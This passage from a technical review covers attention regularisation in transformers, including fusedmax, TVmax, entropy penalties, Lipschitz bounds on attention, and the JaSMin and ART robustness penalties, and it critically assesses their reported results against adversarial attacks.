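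$$\text{fusedmax}(s) = \arg\max_y \; \Big[\, y \cdot s - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert y \rVert^2 - \lambda \sum_j \lvert y_{j+1} - y_j \rvert \,\Big]$$

Completing the square turns this into a search for the row that lies closest to the scores without varying too much:

$$\text{fusedmax}(s) = \arg\min_y \; \Big[\, \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert y - s \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lvert y_{j+1} - y_j \rvert \,\Big]$$

Niculae and Blondel proved that two steps give the exact attention weights. The first smooths the scores without requiring the results to be non-negative and sum to 1. The second subtracts the same constant from every smoothed score and replaces negative results with zero, with the constant chosen so that the weights sum to 1.

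For the scores 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with $\lambda = 0.1$ (the paper's default), the smoothing step replaces the middle two scores with their average, 0.85, lowers that by 0.1, and raises each outer score by 0.1, giving 0.1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.25 and setting negative values to zero leaves the weights 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Without smoothing, sparsemax gives 0, 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and softmax gives 0.15, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.16. The middle tokens get equal weights because their scores differ by less than $2\lambda$. If their scores were 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would differ.

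During training, the backward pass averages the gradient over each merged block, so every score in the block receives the same correction. The merging continues after training, whereas an ordinary penalty acts on the weights only during training.

Niculae and Blondel tested fusedmax on three language tasks. They used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and were the standard design before transformers. The first task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, was 81.66% with softmax, 82.39% with sparsemax and 82.41% with fusedmax. The difference between the last two is about two of the 9,824 test pairs, so almost all of fusedmax's gain over softmax came from allowing zero weights rather than from merging neighbours.

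Results on sentence summarisation gave some evidence that merging helps. On a set of 500 news articles, ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, was 24.47 with softmax, 24.96 with sparsemax and 25.55 with fusedmax. On a second test set, fusedmax scored 33.69, above softmax at 32.92 but only slightly above sparsemax at 33.64.

In translation, fusedmax was often slightly worse than softmax. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 37.20 to 36.73 for English to Italian and from 34.97 to 34.30 for English to Swedish, although it rose from 17.86 to 18.29 for Romanian to English. Niculae and Blondel also tested oscarmax, which gives equal weight to groups of words that need not be next to each other. It beat fusedmax on most of the translation tests but did worse on summarisation and SNLI. The differences are small, but the pattern makes sense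 because, as Niculae and Blondel point out, a summary often replaces a long stretch of text with one expressive word, so it helps to attend to a contiguous block. Translation more often depends on a particular word.

The evidence that fusedmax is easier to interpret is a set of examples. When the network compared "No one is dancing" with a sentence about a concert, fusedmax selected the segment "band is playing". In French it often selected whole grammatical units, such as a noun with its article. These blocks are easier to read than a row of small unequal weights, but the paper did not test whether they helped people understand or predict what the network does.

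### Images and spectra

In an image, one object usually covers many adjacent regions, so the case for smoothing is stronger. In *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020) extended fusedmax to two dimensions. Their function, TVmax, divides an image into a grid and applies total variation along every row and column. They used it in the last attention layer of a network that answers questions about photographs.

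On a standard test of this task, accuracy was 70.56% with softmax, 70.40% with sparsemax and 70.70% with TVmax. Sparsemax alone slightly lowered accuracy, so any gain from TVmax came from merging neighbours, which is the reverse of the SNLI result. However, TVmax beat softmax by only 0.14 percentage points.

Martins and colleagues also compared the attention maps with maps of human attention. The human maps, from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), record which parts of a blurred image people chose to sharpen in order to answer a question. The rank correlation with these maps was 0.33 for softmax, 0.32 for sparsemax and 0.37 for TVmax. Martins and colleagues take this as a sign that TVmax is more interpretable. But people who sharpen an image patch by patch will produce compact patches, and they also tend to favour the centre of the image. TVmax could therefore match the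 human maps better just because it also produces compact patches. A resemblance to human attention also doesn't establish that the network used those regions in the way a person would.

SPEAR, Raghavan and colleagues' model of X-ray diffraction patterns, combines its total-variation penalty with a learned temperature $\tau$, which divides the attention scores before softmax. A lower temperature makes attention sharper. A second penalty, $\lambda_\tau (\log \tau - \log \tau_0)^2$, keeps the temperature near a chosen value $\tau_0$.

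Raghavan and colleagues first tried SPEAR on 500 artificial spectra, each with three bell-shaped peaks and some noise. The model had to predict the height of the third peak. Ordinary attention was spread over all three peaks, even though the predictions depended almost entirely on the third, according to SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. With SPEAR, attention formed a smooth hump over the third peak, and the predictions were about as accurate as with ordinary attention.

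The next test used real diffraction patterns from a thin film whose chemical composition varies across the film. The model had to predict the position of the second peak, which is not the tallest. Both the ordinary model and SPEAR predicted it accurately, but attention and SHAP gave the most importance to tall peaks in the ordinary model and concentrated on the second peak in SPEAR. The penalties therefore changed what the model relied on as well as its attention map. When the target was the film's thermal conductivity, SPEAR made slightly smaller errors and highlighted a peak that Raghavan and colleagues had overlooked in an earlier study. This peak's position correlates modestly with conductivity (0.32, or 0.44 by rank).

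Total variation alone is unlikely to explain this selectivity, because it is lowest when all the weights are equal. The adjustable temperature may have narrowed the attention while total variation kept it from breaking into spikes, but these comparisons turned both on together. Raghavan and colleagues varied the strengths of the two penalties and found the lowest error at intermediate settings. Too much smoothing spread attention beyond the relevant peak and made the predictions worse. A suitable strength therefore depends on how wide the meaningful features are. A physicist can estimate this width for a diffraction peak, but phrases in a text have no typical width.

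### Blurring the scores

*AttentionDrop* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2025) smooths the attention scores before the softmax, and only during training. It replaces each score with a weighted average of itself and the two scores on either side. The averaging weights follow a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is drawn at random for each batch.

Blurring the attention weights gave higher scores in these tests than dropout, the standard method of switching off random units during training. A 6-layer transformer that translates English into German had a BLEU score of 28.7 with blurring and 27.8 with dropout. A 12-layer image classifier had an accuracy of 94.3% with blurring and 93.5% with dropout on CIFAR-10, and 75.1% and 74.2% on CIFAR-100. Blurring slowed image processing by about 6%.

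These gains probably did not come from making neighbours more alike, because the blur is very mild. At the greatest width tested, $\sigma = 0.5$, a blurred score is about 79% its original value, with about 11% from each adjacent score. When the width is below 0.25, as in half of the random draws or more, the neighbours contribute less than 0.1%. Another version of AttentionDrop sets some of the highest scores to zero at random, regardless of position. It did slightly better than blurring on all three tests, with 28.9, 94.5% and 75.3%. A simpler explanation is that any random disturbance of attention makes a network less likely to depend too heavily on a few tokens.

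Baig and colleagues also report that random zeroing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack from 43.1% to 47.2%, but give no such figure for blurring. The attack was probably weak, because the network trained only with dropout kept 43.1% accuracy, whereas the ordinary ResNet-18 in the CURE experiments fell to zero under an attack with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

The experiments did not include causal language models, which predict each token from the earlier ones. The blur would need redesigning for these models, because averaging a token's score with the next token's score would let in information from a token that the mask should hide.

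### Language models with sharper attention

Entropy penalties are relevant to whether a language model benefits from spreading its attention more evenly, though they do not smooth attention across neighbouring tokens. Researchers have tried both raising and lowering entropy. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) trains BERT, a transformer often used for text classification, to have higher attention entropy. The goal is to stop the classifier from reacting to particular words, such as "girl", regardless of context.

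For models that generate text, the gains have come from lower entropy. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, wanted a version of GPT-2 that could run efficiently on encrypted data. They removed its normalisation layers and the non-linear functions in its feed-forward networks, because these are slow to compute under encryption. Many heads in the early layers then spread their attention almost evenly over the whole text. To correct this, they gave each head a target entropy and penalised large departures from it. If $E$ is the average entropy of a head's rows and $T$ is the length of the text, the penalty is

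$$R = \begin{cases} (E - \theta \ln T)^2 & \text{if } \lvert E - \theta \ln T \rvert > \gamma \ln T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

averaged over all heads. The fraction $\theta$ sets the target and is learned separately for each head, while $\gamma$ sets how much departure is free. With 128 tokens, the highest possible entropy is 4.85. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the value that Jha and Reagen chose, a head pays nothing while its entropy is between 1.46 and 3.40. This tolerance matters because some heads have high entropy even in a normal GPT-2. Training can also reduce the penalty by moving the target towards the head's current entropy, so the constraint is a loose one.

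Jha and Reagen trained a stripped-down GPT-2 with 12 layers on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. Adding the penalty and a learned temperature at the same time lowered its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, from 3.48 to 3.21 (7.8%). An unmodified GPT-2 reached 2.69, so the two changes together recovered only about a third of what the model had lost. Jha and Reagen also found that about 90% of the heads in the unmodified model already had moderate entropy, which leaves less for such a penalty to correct.

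*Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention*, from 2025, reports a larger benefit. Its method penalises only excess entropy, and training adjusts the strength of the penalty for each head. This improved the perplexity of GPT-2-style models by up to 20%, and the trained models run no slower. Attention in the early layers became sharper, the heads with the highest entropy disappeared, and the heads' functions overlapped less. The paper argues that ordinary training tends to make attention in early layers too diffuse.

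This result counts against smoothing attention in language models. Suppose a head divides its weight equally among $k$ consecutive tokens in the middle of a text. The entropy is $\ln k$ and the total variation is $2/k$. When the block shrinks from eight tokens to two, entropy falls from 2.08 to 0.69 while total variation rises from 0.25 to 1. For rows like these, a penalty on total variation would favour higher entropy, which is the wrong direction.

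But sharp attention is not valuable in itself. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training a model first on abstract, rule-generated data gave it some useful heads with low entropy. The experimenters then used a penalty to push three heads of a model without this pretraining to the same average entropy of 0.8. Over ten random seeds, it did substantially worse on the test task than the model with the pretrained heads. Low entropy was apparently a side effect of what the heads had learned. Too strong a penalty can also do harm. The language model in *AILA* (2025), which has an adjustable penalty to concentrate attention, predicted the next word better at a moderate setting than at a strong one.

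### Do neighbouring words belong together?

Total variation penalises differences between neighbours. This is reasonable for adjacent pixels or diffraction angles, and sometimes for text, as when a tokeniser splits a long word into pieces. But in "The dog that chased the cats was tired", a head that connects "was" with its subject needs to attend to "dog" and not to the neighbouring "The" and "that", or to "cats", the noun nearest to "was".

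GPT-2 develops some smoothness without any penalty, in the part of its hidden states that depends on position rather than on words. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the model's hidden states at each position over 6,400 texts, so that the effects of particular words mostly cancelled out. They then subtracted the overall mean to get one vector for each position. These vectors change gradually from one position to the next and trace a spiral in most layers.

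Each hidden state is then a positional vector $p$ plus a remainder $c$ that depends on the text (ignoring the overall mean). If $W$ is the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ splits into four parts:

$$(p_i + c_i)^\top W (p_j + c_j) = p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W c_j + c_i^\top W p_j + c_i^\top W c_j$$

The first part depends only on the two positions. It changes gradually as $j$ moves along the text because positional vectors change gradually. If it is highest when $j = i$, the tokens just before $i$ also get high scores, so the head attends to nearby tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part was highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. A smoothness penalty would add little in heads where this part dominates.

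Other heads match content. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Anna Petrova" and later "Anna" again, the head attends to "Petrova" so that the model can repeat it. Song and Zhong found that the last of the four parts, which compares content with content, determines this attention. The words around "Petrova" don't help the head. Putting all its weight on that one token gives a total variation of 2, the highest possible, so a smoothness penalty would be largest for this kind of lookup. A single $\lambda$ applies the same penalty strength to both kinds of head, whereas the entropy penalties above at least adjust to each head.

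The finding about position may not fully apply to newer models. On web text, the size of the positional vectors relative to the hidden states was 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2, which adds positional information inside the attention heads instead of to the embeddings.

Smoothness also depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a transformer with four layers and four heads to add numbers, and its positional vectors were jagged. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for about half of the similarity pattern between positions, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The model got more than 99% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, but less than 20% on average when the numbers had fewer than five digits. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness causes this failure. They did not test this by training a smoother model, and addition may require a jagged pattern, since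 each digit has to be matched with the digit in the same place of another number rather than with the digits beside it.

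## Can attention be kept stable when the input changes?

Total variation and entropy describe an attention map for a single input, whereas robustness depends on how much the map and the head's output change when the input changes slightly. A penalty meant to stabilise attention therefore has to act on the derivative of attention with respect to the input, which is unbounded for ordinary attention.

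### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A head with three tokens, each represented by a single number, is enough to show the problem. Let the tokens be $x$, $R$ and $-R$, and let the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. When $x = 0$, the first token's three scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. If $x$ rises to a small number $\varepsilon$, the score for $R$ becomes $\varepsilon R$ and the score for $-R$ becomes $-\varepsilon R$. Attention shifts towards $R$, and the output rises by about

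$$\frac{1 + 2R^2}{3}\,\varepsilon$$

The output therefore moves as far as the input when $R$ is 1, but 67 times as far when $R$ is 10 and 6,667 times as far when $R$ is 100. Softmax never exceeds its limit of 1/2. The growth comes from $R$, which both multiplies the change in the scores and sets the distance between the values that the weights combine. Kim and colleagues' 2021 proof uses the same growth. Castin and colleagues summarise the proof as giving a lower bound that rises with the square of $R$, where $R$ is now the greatest length a token's vector may have.

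Limiting the length of the vectors, as normalisation layers do, restores a finite constant. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved this for any closed and bounded set of inputs. But the constant still depends on the number of tokens, $n$. Castin and colleagues proved that it is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

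where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. For fixed $R$, this grows with the square root of $n$. The reason is easiest to see when every token puts all its attention on the same token. If that token's value moves by a distance $\delta$, all $n$ outputs move by $\delta$, and the combined change has length $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. With 100 tokens the output moves 10 times as far as the value, and with 10,000 tokens it moves 100 times as far. A nearly identical bound holds for the masked attention of models that generate text.

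For extremely long inputs, a different bound applies that does not depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially with $R^2$, so it is of little practical help. Castin and colleagues estimate that the square-root rate remains possible at any realistic text length, given the weights and vector lengths of trained BERT and GPT-2 models.

The local Lipschitz constant of attention can grow more slowly with text length on ordinary text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured it on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the constant, whereas in the worst case, where it grows with the square root, the constant quadruples. Inputs built to be as unstable as possible reached the square-root rate. The trained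 GPT-2, the only trained generative model in the comparison, was an exception. Its constant could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because the vectors entering attention were larger in magnitude in longer texts.

This dependence on length makes it hard to build a strict limit into a language model. Dividing the attention output by a bound that holds at every length would make attention far too weak on short texts. An image transformer doesn't have this problem because it always receives the same number of patches.

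### The slope of softmax

The bounds above depend on the size of the inputs and the weight matrices, but not on what the attention map looks like. To bring the map in, start with the derivative of softmax. If $p_i$ is the weight that softmax gives to the score $s_i$, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = p_i - p_i^2, \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

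Raising a score increases its own weight and takes from every other weight in proportion to its size. Collected into a matrix, these derivatives are the softmax Jacobian:

$$J = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

Here $\text{diag}(p)$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a row of two tokens, the spectral norm of $J$, which is softmax's local Lipschitz constant, is exactly $2p_1p_2$. Longer rows have no such simple formula, but Yudin and colleagues proved that the norm is never more than

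$$g_1 = p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights in the row.

The proof is short. Let $y$ be the direction in which a change of scores moves the weights most, scaled so that its entry for the largest weight is 1. Yudin and colleagues show that its entries sum to zero and that none of the others is positive, so the others sum to $-1$. Since $J$ stretches $y$ by the factor $\sigma$ without turning it, the first entry of $Jy$ gives

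$$\sigma = p_1\Big(1 - p_1 + \sum_{j>1} p_j \lvert y_j \rvert\Big)$$

The last sum is a weighted average of the remaining attention weights, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, $p_2$.

| Row of weights | True norm | $g_1$ | Older bound, $2p_1(1-p_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.388 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

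As in the earlier examples, softmax is least stable when a row splits its weight evenly between two tokens, and stable when the row is very sharp or very flat. On the attention maps of ViT-L, a large image transformer, $g_1$ exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the older bound. Computing $g_1$ requires only the two largest weights in each row, so it takes little enough compute to use during training.

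For a whole attention head, Yudin and colleagues derive the bound

$$\lVert J_{\text{head}} \rVert \le \lVert W_V \rVert \Big( \lVert P \rVert + 2 \lVert X \rVert^2 \lVert A \rVert \max_i \lVert J_i \rVert \Big)$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix, $P$ the attention map, $X$ the matrix of input vectors and $J_i$ the softmax Jacobian of row $i$. The second term covers changes in the attention weights. Because it uses the maximum over rows, one evenly split row is enough to make it large. The first term covers changes in the values while the weights stay fixed. If 100 tokens all attend to a single token, $\lVert P \rVert$ is 10, the shared-target effect described above. If each attends to a different token, or if all spread their attention evenly, it is 1. Sharp attention thus makes the weights stable, but it can leave the output very sensitive to one popular token.

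Sharp attention can also be fragile when a network produces it by subtraction. Differential attention, a recent variant, computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first to remove attention to irrelevant tokens. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) analysed how the subtraction affects stability. Suppose both maps are equally sensitive to the input and the multiple is 0.8, its usual starting value. When the input changes, the difference moves only 0.2 times as much as one map alone if the maps shift in the same direction, but 1.8 times as much if they shift in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposite shifts, because the subtraction sharpens attention only when the maps disagree. In their tests on image models, attacks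 generally succeeded at least as often against differential attention as against ordinary attention. Adding layers helped against small changes but not against large ones.

### JaSMin

Yudin and colleagues turned their bound into a penalty called JaSMin, short for Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization. In its basic form it takes the least stable row of each head and adds up the results over all heads and layers:

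$$R_0 = \sum_{\text{heads}} \max_i \log g_1(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is now the whole of row $i$. A head can lower this penalty by making its rows sharper or flatter. Keeping $g_1$ below 0.1, for instance, rules out every row whose largest weight lies between about 0.11 and 0.89. The two ways out are not equal, since $\log g_1$ falls without limit as a row concentrates on one token, whereas a row spread evenly over $N$ tokens can go no lower than $\log(1/N)$.

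A second form of the penalty favours flat rows by replacing $g_1$ with the ratio $g_1/g_k$, where $g_k = p_k(1 - p_k + p_{k+1})$ is the same formula applied to the $k$-th largest weight. The ratio is lowest, at 1, when the largest weights are equal. With $k = 10$, the penalty therefore pushes each head to spread its attention evenly over at least ten tokens.

Yudin and colleagues took ViT-B, a 12-layer image transformer already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained networks with Specformer, a method Hu and colleagues published in 2024. Specformer penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, so it limits the weights that produce the attention map rather than the map itself. In the table, "PGD" is projected gradient descent with four steps,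 and the fractions give the largest change allowed to each pixel, relative to the full pixel range.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Specformer, all three matrices | 90.1% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, basic form | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, $k=10$ | 91.1% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
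| **Imagenette** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 45.0% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Specformer, query matrix only | 98.1% | 45.8% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| JaSMin, $k=30$ | 97.1% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| JaSMin, $k=70$ | 96.4% | 46.0% | 18.6% | 12.0% |

JaSMin made the networks less sensitive. On CIFAR-100 it considerably reduced the spectral norm of the Jacobian of nearly the whole network, while Specformer hardly changed the average norm. But the gain in robustness was small. The basic form of JaSMin lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised accuracy under the larger PGD attack by 5.8 points, and AutoAttack still fooled the network on more than 96% of the images.

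The results on CIFAR-10 were no better. JaSMin reached at most 4.4% accuracy there under AutoAttack, and Specformer matched it with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. CURE, the curvature penalty, kept 38.5% on the same dataset under pixel changes four times as large, although on a different kind of network and with much lower clean accuracy. Even when the softmax is stable, the rest of the network can amplify a disturbance, and bounding an entire transformer is harder.

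The strength of the penalty also matters. On CIFAR-100, the $k=30$ form with $\lambda = 0.01$ lowered clean accuracy to 86.5% and did little for robustness, with accuracy at 14.4% under the larger PGD attack. Constraining attention over many patches apparently deprived the network of information it needed.

JaSMin does not transfer easily to models that generate text. Yudin and colleagues point out that under a causal mask, the first $k-1$ tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to, so $g_k$ is zero and the ratio $g_1/g_k$ has no upper limit. The basic form stays finite, but it would give the maximum penalty to a causal head that spreads its attention evenly, however long the text is. This is because the penalty takes the worst row, and the second token in such a head has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the least stable row possible. The head could lower the penalty only by sharpening its attention.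 A version for language models would need to skip or discount the early tokens.

### ART

The most striking robustness figures for a penalty of this kind come from text classification. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, penalise the sensitivity of the whole attention output, including the values as well as the weights. Their sensitivity tensor has an entry for every pair of an output number and an input number. If $Z_{if}$ is the $f$-th number in the output for token $i$, and $X_{jg}$ is the $g$-th number in the input vector of token $j$, then

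$$T_{ifjg} \ge \left\lvert \frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}} \right\rvert$$

for every input in a chosen range. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,f,j,g} T_{ifjg}$$

The published algorithm finds the entries by interval arithmetic. It starts with the range of each input number and computes the resulting ranges of the queries, keys and values, then of the scores, the attention weights and finally the derivative. The ranges widen at each step. For example, if two scores each lie between 0 and 1, the computed upper limit on an attention weight is $e/2$, or 1.36, although the true maximum is 0.73 and no attention weight can exceed 1.

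Bouri and colleagues tested ART on BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The tasks were to judge whether IMDB film reviews are positive and, in QNLI, to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They ran three automatic attacks on 1,000 test examples from each dataset, altering up to 40% of the tokens to try to change the prediction. TextFooler replaces important words with near-synonyms, BERT-Attack uses another BERT model to propose replacements, and TextBugger also introduces typing errors.

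| Task and training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB, ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI, ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI, ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

With 1,000 examples, the margin of error is about two to three percentage points, so chance cannot explain these gains. The best earlier defence against TextFooler on IMDB scored 84.4%, close enough that ART's lead over it could be due to chance. On QNLI, the best competitor reached only 27.6%. ART also added almost nothing to the training time, as one pass through the IMDB training set took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 45.56 for adversarial training with PGD.

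If these numbers are right, ART makes a text classifier robust with almost no drawback. However, Bouri and colleagues report no attack adapted to the defence. The three standard text attacks they use alter words one at a time, guided by the model's responses, so a penalty that flattens those responses could defeat them in the same way as gradient masking. An adapted attack might start from many random substitutions, or reuse altered reviews that already fool an ordinary BERT.

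On CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer trained with ART kept 25.5% accuracy under a single-step attack and 26.3% under PGD with the same limit on pixel changes. PGD takes several steps and should lower accuracy at least as much as the single-step attack, so this result suggests gradient masking. Bouri and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which severely reduced JaSMin's scores.

Some of the clean accuracies are also hard to explain. In a comparison of $\lambda$ values, the paper reports a clean accuracy of about 99.7% on IMDB at most settings, nearly eight points above its main result. If the evaluation included reviews that the model had trained on, the robust accuracies would be too high as well. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of one small image model rose from 64.7% to 85.7% with ART. A smoothness penalty is unlikely to have such an effect, so the two training runs probably differed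 in some other way.

ART added only two or three seconds to each pass, too little time for any computer to calculate the full sensitivity tensor by the published algorithm. For 256 tokens, the longest input in the BERT experiments, the tensor has more than 3 billion entries for each of the 144 heads. The training code presumably uses a faster method, and an appendix mentions a gradient-based approximation, so it is unclear exactly what the training penalised.

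A network can also reduce this penalty without becoming more stable. The tensor contains derivatives of a head's output before the layer's next matrix, the output projection, is applied. If training makes the value matrix 100 times smaller and the output projection 100 times larger, every derivative in the tensor becomes 100 times smaller, but the network computes the same function. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ART lowered the total sensitivity of one layer by a factor of about 20,000, from 833 to 0.04. Some of that drop may come from this kind of rescaling. Rescaling would also help explain why the choice of $\lambda$ hardly mattered. Robust accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler stayed between 81.5% and 85.3% for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9. JaSMin can't be reduced this way because it depends only on the attention weights.

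Bouri and colleagues also report certified accuracy, the share of predictions that no change of a given size can alter. On IMDB it is 99.4% for changes of up to 0.1 in embedding space. But the derivation accounts only for changes in the winning class's score. If two classes have scores of 3 and 2, the margin is 1. A change that lowers the first score by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6 flips the prediction, although neither score moved by as much as the margin. The certified figures are therefore not guarantees. The evidence for ART comes from the three text attacks, and the method needs an independent test with stronger ones.

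### Matching attention maps under attack

A more direct approach is to attack the input during training and penalise any change in the attention map. Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021), in *Can't Fool Me*, did this for a transformer that assigns topic labels to videos. The model has a single attention layer, with eight heads for the pictures and eight for the sound, and it receives a list of features for each frame instead of the raw video. For every training video, the method makes an attacked copy by moving the features a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss. The network then trains on a sum of three parts:

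$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{attacked}} + \lambda \lVert P - P_{\text{attacked}} \rVert_F$$

$P$ and $P_{\text{attacked}}$ are the attention maps for the two versions, each averaged over the heads.

The tests on YouTube-8M, a dataset of several million labelled videos, measured global average precision, which is high when the model ranks correct labels above wrong ones. The ordinary model scored 92.0% on clean videos and 72.9% on attacked ones. Training on attacked copies without the attention penalty raised the score on attacked videos to 82.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 91.0%. The full method also scored 92.0% on clean videos. The advantage was smaller on finance videos, the smallest category tested, where the full method scored 79.9% on clean videos and 71.5% on attacked ones.

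This test used the same single-step attack that the networks had trained against, so the scores may overstate their robustness. Choudhary and colleagues also used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction, and again found the penalised network the most robust. But both attacks rely on gradients, so neither rules out gradient masking.

A network can also easily minimise the penalty by producing the same attention map for every input. The trained network seems to have moved in that direction. In an example that Choudhary and colleagues plot, the largest weight on any frame fell by an order of magnitude. Over the whole test set, the mean squared difference between clean and attacked maps fell from $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Choudhary and colleagues welcome the flatter maps as a sign that the model treats neighbouring frames consistently. But the model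 may instead have learned to average the frames, which is good enough for labelling a video as, say, a cooking programme. Its unchanged clean score is consistent with this. Averaging would not let a language model find one particular name in a long text. A map that never changes would also be useless as an explanation.

### Does stable attention learn more slowly?

Some researchers expect stability to have a price in training speed. *On the Ricci Curvature of Attention Maps and Transformers Training and Robustness* (2024) treats an attention map as a network of tokens, joined by links whose strengths are the attention weights. Ricci curvature, a concept from geometry, compares the surroundings of two linked tokens $u$ and $v$:

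$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W(\mu_u, \mu_v)}{d(u,v)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the tokens in the network, $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$ describe how each token's links are distributed over its neighbours, and $W$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The curvature is 1 when the two distributions are identical, because $W$ is then zero, and it can be negative when they are very different. This curvature is unrelated to trajectory curvature or input curvature.

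The paper argues that low curvature makes training converge faster and high curvature makes a transformer more robust, so a designer must trade faster training against robustness. The convergence theorem applies to a heavily simplified transformer with one head, identical layers, the same matrix for queries and keys, and no feed-forward networks. Its proof also appears to contain a mistake. It equates the smallest eigenvalue of $I - P$ with 1 minus the smallest eigenvalue of the attention map $P$, but it should be 1 minus the largest. For instance, if $P$ has eigenvalues of 1 and $-0.5$, the smallest eigenvalue of $I - P$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, but the proof's formula gives $1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$.

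Calculating the curvature at every training step would take too long, so the experiments penalise or reward the variance of the attention weights instead. Higher variance means more uneven attention, which tends to lower the curvature. In an 8-layer image transformer with one head per layer, rewarding variance made the training loss fall faster, as the theory predicts. In BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, the average difference over 30 runs was in the same direction, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

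The evidence on robustness is weaker. It comes from existing models that differ in many ways besides curvature, tested with random changes to the input, not attacks. When the test images were randomly flipped, blurred or rotated, ViT, whose attention maps had more positive curvature, lost 6.7 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, while DeiT, another image transformer, lost 8.4. Two small language models showed the same pattern. For the networks trained with the variance penalty, the paper reports only the gap between training and test accuracy, which measures overfitting, not robustness to altered inputs. On CIFAR-10, the networks with lower variance had a larger gap (9.5 points against 5.6) but also higher test accuracy (60.9% against 55.7%). The proposed trade-off between fast convergence and robustness therefore remains a hypothesis.

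Yudin and colleagues give a firmer reason to expect slow learning when attention is either very sharp or very flat. They show that the softmax Jacobian that governs a head's stability also limits the gradients that train its query and key matrices. The limit is about 13 times lower when every row of attention weights is split 0.98 to 0.02 between two tokens than when every row is split evenly. A head with perfectly stable attention weights would receive no gradient to change where it attends. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, JaSMin at moderate strength did not make these gradients vanish. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a hundred times the strength used for the $k=10$ result in the table, the gradients behaved very differently during training and the network classified images poorly.

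## What does it cost to make a whole language model smooth?

A penalty on attention doesn't stop the rest of the network from amplifying a disturbance. Researchers have tried to control the whole model with hard bounds and soft penalties. A hard bound uses the network's design or training procedure to limit its Lipschitz constant across all possible inputs. A soft penalty is a term in the loss that grows when a small change to a training example changes the model's output, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be smooth.

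Hard bounds have so far either greatly reduced language models' accuracy or been too loose to be informative. Soft penalties have barely reduced accuracy, and have sometimes raised it, but there is little evidence that they make language models robust.

### Bounds multiply from layer to layer

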